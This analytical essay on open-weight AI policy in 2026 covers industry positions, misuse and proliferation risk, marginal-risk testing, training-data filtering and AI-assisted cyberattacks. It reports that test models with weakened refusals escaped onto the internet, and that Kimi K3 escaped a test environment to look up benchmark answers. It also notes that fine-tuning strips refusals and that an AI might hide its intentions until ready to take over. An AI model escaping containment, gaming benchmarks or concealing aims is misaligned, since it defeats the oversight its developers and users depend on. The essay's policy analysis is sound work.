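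The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories admit that developers cannot control a model once it is released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also defend distillation as a common technique and want narrow legal remedies for its unlawful forms. They argue that open models support competition and customer control, and that defenders against cyberattack need strong models of their own.

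The signatories warn of "single points of failure" and of gains "concentrated in a few hands", as bayeslord might. But they also want public investment in AI and speak repeatedly of American leadership, which fits poorly with a separation of AI and state.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and the list grew to more than 200 names, including Andreessen Horowitz, Amazon, Mozilla and Replit, whose head had cheered the LLaMA leak. Microsoft's position had changed quickly. According to LeCun's posts on Hugging Face, its president, Brad Smith, had argued against him in Paris in November 2023 and denied that Llama was open because one man controls Meta.

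Axios noted that a company's business model helps to predict its position. Nvidia gains from every extra model that needs chips, while labs that sell access to closed models face lower margins if open ones win. OpenAI and Google seem to be exceptions, but signing required little of them, because the letter contains requests to the government and no promise to release anything.

Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused it of using safety to defend its business. Amodei, its chief executive, replied in a post for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and a secret model would serve it better than a public one. He also fears misuse, but a ban on use by American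 businesses would not stop criminals. He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control, and disagreed that openness necessarily makes AI safer. He proposed three measures instead:

- a ban on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, with stricter action against smuggling;
- a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation;
- mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

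Amodei's position is more consistent than his critics acknowledged, but it is not neutral between open and closed models. He says himself that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. Since most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, measures that slow Chinese developers would also widen the gap between open and closed models and undo some of bayeslord's alpha dissipation. Whether that is a reason to reject the measures depends on how one weighs Amodei's first fear against e/acc's.

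E/acc supporters could take more comfort from an episode that June. The Next Web reported that the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after Fable 5 launched. Anthropic called the order disproportionate, but it could not practically check nationality across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. Customers who had built a business on either model lost access because of a dispute they had no part in. This could not have happened to anyone with the weights on their own machine.

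### When companies stop releasing

Meta's support for open weights has been conditional. Zuckerberg had never promised to release everything, and in an April 2024 interview he said Meta would hold a model back if its abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced because of the risks of superintelligence. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its releases. Meta released the closed Muse Spark in April 2026, but it released open weights again in August and October.

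The stated reason was safety, but the commercial reason had also changed. In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that Meta did not sell access to models. Meta now offers Muse Ember through a paid interface, as its closed competitors do with their models. Each such product makes the argument in his letter less applicable to Meta, even if he still believes it.

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year. He said he wanted to start a company to pursue AI that learns how the physical world works. By early 2026 he was executive chairman of that company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, according to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). It would be wrong to present his departure as a protest against closed models, though he did tell the UN audience that he had tried to interest Meta's leaders in an international open model and that the idea "didn't quite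 fly".

If a company stops releasing open weights, its old ones remain available, so the loss is gradual. By Mozilla's figures, a year without any open releases would increase open models' lag behind closed ones from 4.4 months to 16.4. If the length of tasks closed models can handle kept doubling every 5.5 months, it would then be about eight times that of open models (2 to the power 16.4/5.5), up from 1.74 times.

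Some suppliers of open models have steadier reasons to continue than others. Nvidia will want open models for as long as it sells chips to the people who run them. A laboratory that releases weights to win attention or hurt a leader has a reason to stop once it takes the lead. If e/acc supporters want open weights as a protection, they should probably care less about which company is most open this year and more about which would still gain from openness after taking the lead.

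LeCun wants open models that don't depend on one company's generosity. After leaving Meta he helped start Project Tapestry, in which countries, universities and firms would train one open model together. Each participant would keep its own data and computers and send the others only updated weights. This arrangement would prevent any single board from closing the model and make it hard for any one government to order it closed. In his UN speech he said a first workshop, in Paris in May 2026, had drawn participants from countries including India, Japan, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, as well as Nvidia, IBM and Intel.

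Tapestry would be a better safeguard than Llama, but only if it worked well. LeCun says that people will use the best system available, so a federation of volunteers would have to keep pace with far richer companies. It would also be building the kind of model he regards as a dead end. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he complained at the VivaTech conference that the laboratories' shared faith in language models had produced a monoculture. Tapestry might give every country its own version of such a model without adding much of the variance that Verdon values.

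## The objection from misuse and proliferation, and the replies

If Project Tapestry succeeded, its members would share a model that no company or government could withdraw. Critics of open weights regard that as the danger, because a criminal gang could keep using the model just as a clinic in Senegal could.

### How the objection works

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that developers cannot recall open weights and that users can bypass the safeguards. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

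1. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot get them back.
2. The developer cannot see what those people do with the model, refuse a request or bar a user.
3. Fine-tuning can remove the model's own refusals.
4. Everyone who holds the file therefore has everything the model can do, including people who intend harm.

Few people dispute the first three steps. Even the companies that signed the July 2026 letter conceded that developers lose control of a released model. On the third step, CTC Sentinel (2026) reported that the organization Tech Against Terrorism ran a benchmark and found almost no guardrails on open-weight models that users had modified in this way. People mainly disagree about how much harm follows from the fourth step.

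The risk of misuse grows with the number of people who hold a dangerous model, because one bad holder is enough. Suppose that three people hold such a model and each independently has a 10% chance of misusing it. Unlike the three officials who decided by majority, each can act alone, so the chance that at least one of them misuses it is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. With a million holders and a one-in-a-million chance for each, it is about 63%. Verdon's redundancy protects against a bad decision at the top, but it makes misuse more likely. How much that matters depends on the harm one person can do with the model, since society can tolerate many spammers but not many people who can start an epidemic.

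Besides misuse by people, the other danger is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that neither its developer nor its user chose. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, worries chiefly about loss of control. He debated Verdon on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in 2024 and pressed him on whether society should ban any technology at all. They considered cases ranging from leaded petrol to an imaginary method of destroying the universe, and argued over whether anyone should publish the designs of the F-16 fighter.

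Such examples are far-fetched, but they separate the principle of openness from the facts about present models. Anyone who would keep even one blueprint secret accepts that openness has a limit, and must then explain why AI models fall within it. Releasing F-16 blueprints would be less dangerous than it sounds, since almost nobody could build the aircraft from them. Model weights are closer to the finished aircraft, because the holder needs only computers to run them.

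Closed models can also escape control. Closed models carried out the attack in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI (2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, whose refusals had both been weakened for a test of hacking ability. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in software on OpenAI's network. Hugging Face's staff used open models to work out what had happened.

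Open weights therefore helped the defenders in this case. But OpenAI could deactivate the prototype and encrypt it afterwards. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the open-weight Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment that August to look up a benchmark's answers. Moonshot could not deactivate the copies that other people held.

### Marginal risk

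A model that could help a criminal may not make the world more dangerous if the criminal already has equally good help. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could do with closed models or existing technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method: specify the threat, assess the existing risk, assess the existing defences, give evidence of the added risk, assess how hard the added risk is to defend against, and state the assumptions.

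In a biological example, someone with a little scientific training who wants to make a known pathogen already has textbooks, search engines and older models. Existing defences include the checks that some DNA suppliers make on their customers and the practical difficulty of laboratory work. The fourth step requires evidence that compares the new model with those older sources of help.

Before OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it compared a version fine-tuned for misuse with o3, one of its closed models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security contests in which the model has to break into a system. The modified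 model still did worse than o3, which was itself below OpenAI's "High" risk level. In biology, that level means roughly that a model could help a novice create a known threat.

gpt-oss added perhaps a little to the biological capabilities already available in other open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biological tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well.

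OpenAI's test is good evidence that the release added little risk in 2025. OpenAI has better training tools than almost any attacker, so few people could have made the model more dangerous at the time. But the release is permanent, so someone in 2028 will still be able to fine-tune the same weights with newer methods that the test could not cover.

Comparing each new model only with existing open models also misses how risk accumulates. If each new open model solves five percentage points more of a hacking test than the last, each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, yet ten releases add fifty points. Marginal risk is a fair way to judge one company's decision, but someone also has to track the total risk.

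A comparison with closed models can also mislead, because their developers monitor users and refuse requests. The relevant baseline is the help a criminal can actually get from a closed service, which is usually less than the model could give. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that there was too little research to determine the marginal risk of open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with such baselines.

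### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Fine-tuning can make a model reveal dangerous knowledge it was trained to withhold, so developers might do better to keep that knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove material about biological threats. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, and filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might recover some of what the filter had removed.

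Moonshot tried something similar with hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed its model getting better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the later stages of training, removed that material, and kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, giving it three attempts at each task to get its own code to run on the target.

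| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (also open) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

How large the marginal risk looks depends on which model is the baseline. K3.1 Pro is far more capable than its predecessor but slightly behind DeepSeek's model, which people could already use. Without the removal, it would have been ahead. Moonshot was following a stated principle that open weights should not extend the limit of what AI can do in hacking. It also kept K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, arguing that abilities should spread gradually.

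The removal kept Moonshot within its principle but would make little difference to an attacker. The released model would exploit about eight out of ten comparable flaws, compared with about nine for the unfiltered model. Maier also thinks the reduction was modest.

Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking. A model can do most useful work without the facts in a recipe for a pathogen. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the user means to fix it or exploit it, so a developer cannot remove all of that skill and still sell a good programming model. The two experiments don't prove this, since Moonshot filtered only the later stages and might have achieved more by starting earlier.

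No one can count on open models to stay weak at hacking by accident, either. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models on exploits, and suggested that Moonshot had trained it on Claude's outputs, which contain little about attacks because Anthropic blocks such requests. If that explains the gap, the protection it gave lasted only until October.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

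On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers were using programs that direct an AI model through the steps of a break-in. Security firms had created these programs to test their clients' defences. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

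The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks to the wide availability of such programs and to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to closed models to people the developers would turn away. So open weights are part of the problem, but without them attackers could still buy access to closed models.

This gives some support to the reply that determined attackers will get models anyway. The reply is good for states and well-funded gangs, which can steal weights, buy access or train a model of their own, but less convincing for a lone amateur. Also, nobody can cut off a downloaded copy of a model, whereas a closed developer that spots a reseller can cut off the account. The reseller may open another, but that takes time and money.

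The agency added that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, that their tools gave them no new abilities, and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The models still made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which a strict test of marginal risk might miss. An attacker who once needed a month to find a forgotten password may now find it in minutes and move on to a thousand other companies. A useful measure of marginal risk therefore has to count the cost and number of attacks as well as their sophistication.

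### Whether defenders can keep up

Advocates of open weights answer that defenders need strong models too. They are right, and Hugging Face's use of its own models in July is a good example. Defence has an advantage when a program's maintainers can search it for flaws before anyone attacks it, when one repair protects every user, and when users install the repair promptly. Maintainers of popular open-source software can check each new version with the same model an attacker will later use, and publish only the versions that pass.

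In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* an argument by Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers, even when they have it. An attacker's program can immediately detect whether a break-in has worked, and little is lost if it hasn't. Defenders get no such clear signal, and they work on live systems, where a faulty repair can shut down the company they are protecting. A person therefore has to approve each step, which is slow. Chismon expected attackers to benefit more for the time being.

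Events since then fit his view. When he wrote, software makers had been releasing patches at a record rate for months, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The rise came that autumn and hit organizations that had neglected basic security, which suggests that equal access to tools helps those who can act on what the tools find.

Defense is harder in biology than in software because nobody can send out a patch for the human body, and a vaccine needs trials and factories even if a model designs it quickly. Buterin's proposal to clean indoor air would help because it works against many pathogens, but people have to install the equipment before an attack.

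Defenders could also get strong models without everyone else getting them. After the July incident, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access through a programme for vetted security teams. Supporters of e/acc can reply that a company then decides who counts as a defender, and a government can overrule the company. The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that this worry is reasonable. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) notes that the administration lifted the order only after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to further safeguards. A security team that relied on either model would have been without it during that time. Vetted access is probably the better answer for the most dangerous abilities, and open models are a sensible backup for the rest.

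### Liability and markets

Verdon's answer is to hold the people who deploy an AI system responsible for what it does, which requires no gatekeeper. He also expects markets to reward reliable systems, because customers won't pay for unreliable ones. This is sensible for ordinary business. A bank that uses an open model to run its payments has customers and assets to lose, so it will test the model carefully. The same pressure might reduce the risk of losing control of AI, at least where the damage is small enough for the company to pay for.

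Liability and market pressure do nothing to restrain a deployer who intends harm. A ransomware gang is already breaking the law, hides its identity and often works from a country that won't extradite. The gang also wants a reliable model, but by that it means one that follows its instructions and breaks into a hospital's network on the first attempt, so the market rewards the wrong thing. Liability could reach such cases only by extending to the model's developer, as SB 1047 tried to do, and e/acc's allies fought that bill.

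### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander accepts most of the objection but does not want a ban. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he calls himself neutral. He thinks open weights probably cannot last, because anyone can retrain a model to do what its maker forbade. But he also thinks they may determine whether people in the future are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

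On loss of control, he says that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so the large companies don't have a safe system for hobbyists to make unsafe. If they did find one, closed models' lead would give them about six months to prepare before open models became equally dangerous. He worried more when OpenAI began, because he expected AI to consist of clever algorithms that would let anyone with an open model become a leading laboratory. In practice, most people can use the weights but cannot build the next model from them.

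Six months may be too high an estimate, since Epoch AI's average is closer to four. The warning is also useful only if the closed laboratories notice the danger and tell people.

His argument about misuse is political. He cites 9/11, COVID and the Hugging Face incident as evidence that the public hates to prepare for a threat but reacts strongly once it arrives. He concludes that political effort in advance is worthwhile only for dangers where the first disaster would leave no time to respond. He counts a takeover by a superintelligent AI among these, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He excludes hacking because a few billion dollars of damage would make governments act.

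Bioterrorism is the difficult case. Alexander observes that the median non-state attack listed on Wikipedia killed no one, and that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He therefore expects a small attack to provoke a ban before a large one is possible. But he admits that attacks are rare and AI is advancing quickly, so there may be no small attack before a large one becomes possible.

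By a rough calculation, the chance of a warning attack depends heavily on the pace. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. Suppose attempts come at random, on average once every two years. If effectiveness doubles every six months, nine doublings take four and a half years, and the chance of at least one warning attack in that time is 89%. If it doubles every month, they take nine months and the chance falls to 31%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well, which would raise both figures.

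Alexander deals less well with irreversibility. A government that bans open weights after the first attack can prevent the next release, but the attacker's model will still be on thousands of hard drives. Waiting for a warning is safe only if the models already released by then can't enable a larger attack. That risk is tolerable for hacking, but biology calls for testing each model before its release. Alexander's position allows this, since he doesn't object to otherwise good policies that happen to make open releases harder.

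### What controls can reach after a release

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026, Lawfare) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The model file itself is a poor chokepoint. Just Security points out that controls on open models would require developers to check who was downloading them, which would end open access, and would still do little about domestic misuse.

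The companies that run models for other people are a more promising target. According to Lawfare, the measures under discussion in Washington include liability for companies that host Chinese models, and the Treasury Secretary has said that sanctions are possible. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls, but it also recommends that policymakers look to the firms that provide access.

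For now, hosts can screen people who use the largest open models because those models are too big for most people to run themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. That is more than five times the memory of the two desktop computers that Meta suggests for Muse Spark Open. Most people who want to use K3 at full precision have to rent machines, and the owner can ask who they are and bar those who attack others. E/acc would dislike this, but a customer refused by one host can try another, which no customer of a closed model can do. Screening fails for a small model such as Muse Glimmer, which runs at home, and it will fail for more models as developers fit greater abilities into fewer parameters.

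The decision to release an open-weight model is the last effective control on it. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from the duty to reduce foreseeable risks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would reserve the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, for open releases that surpass the best closed models. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind those closed models, so it would have escaped this testing even though it solved four in five of the hacking tasks.
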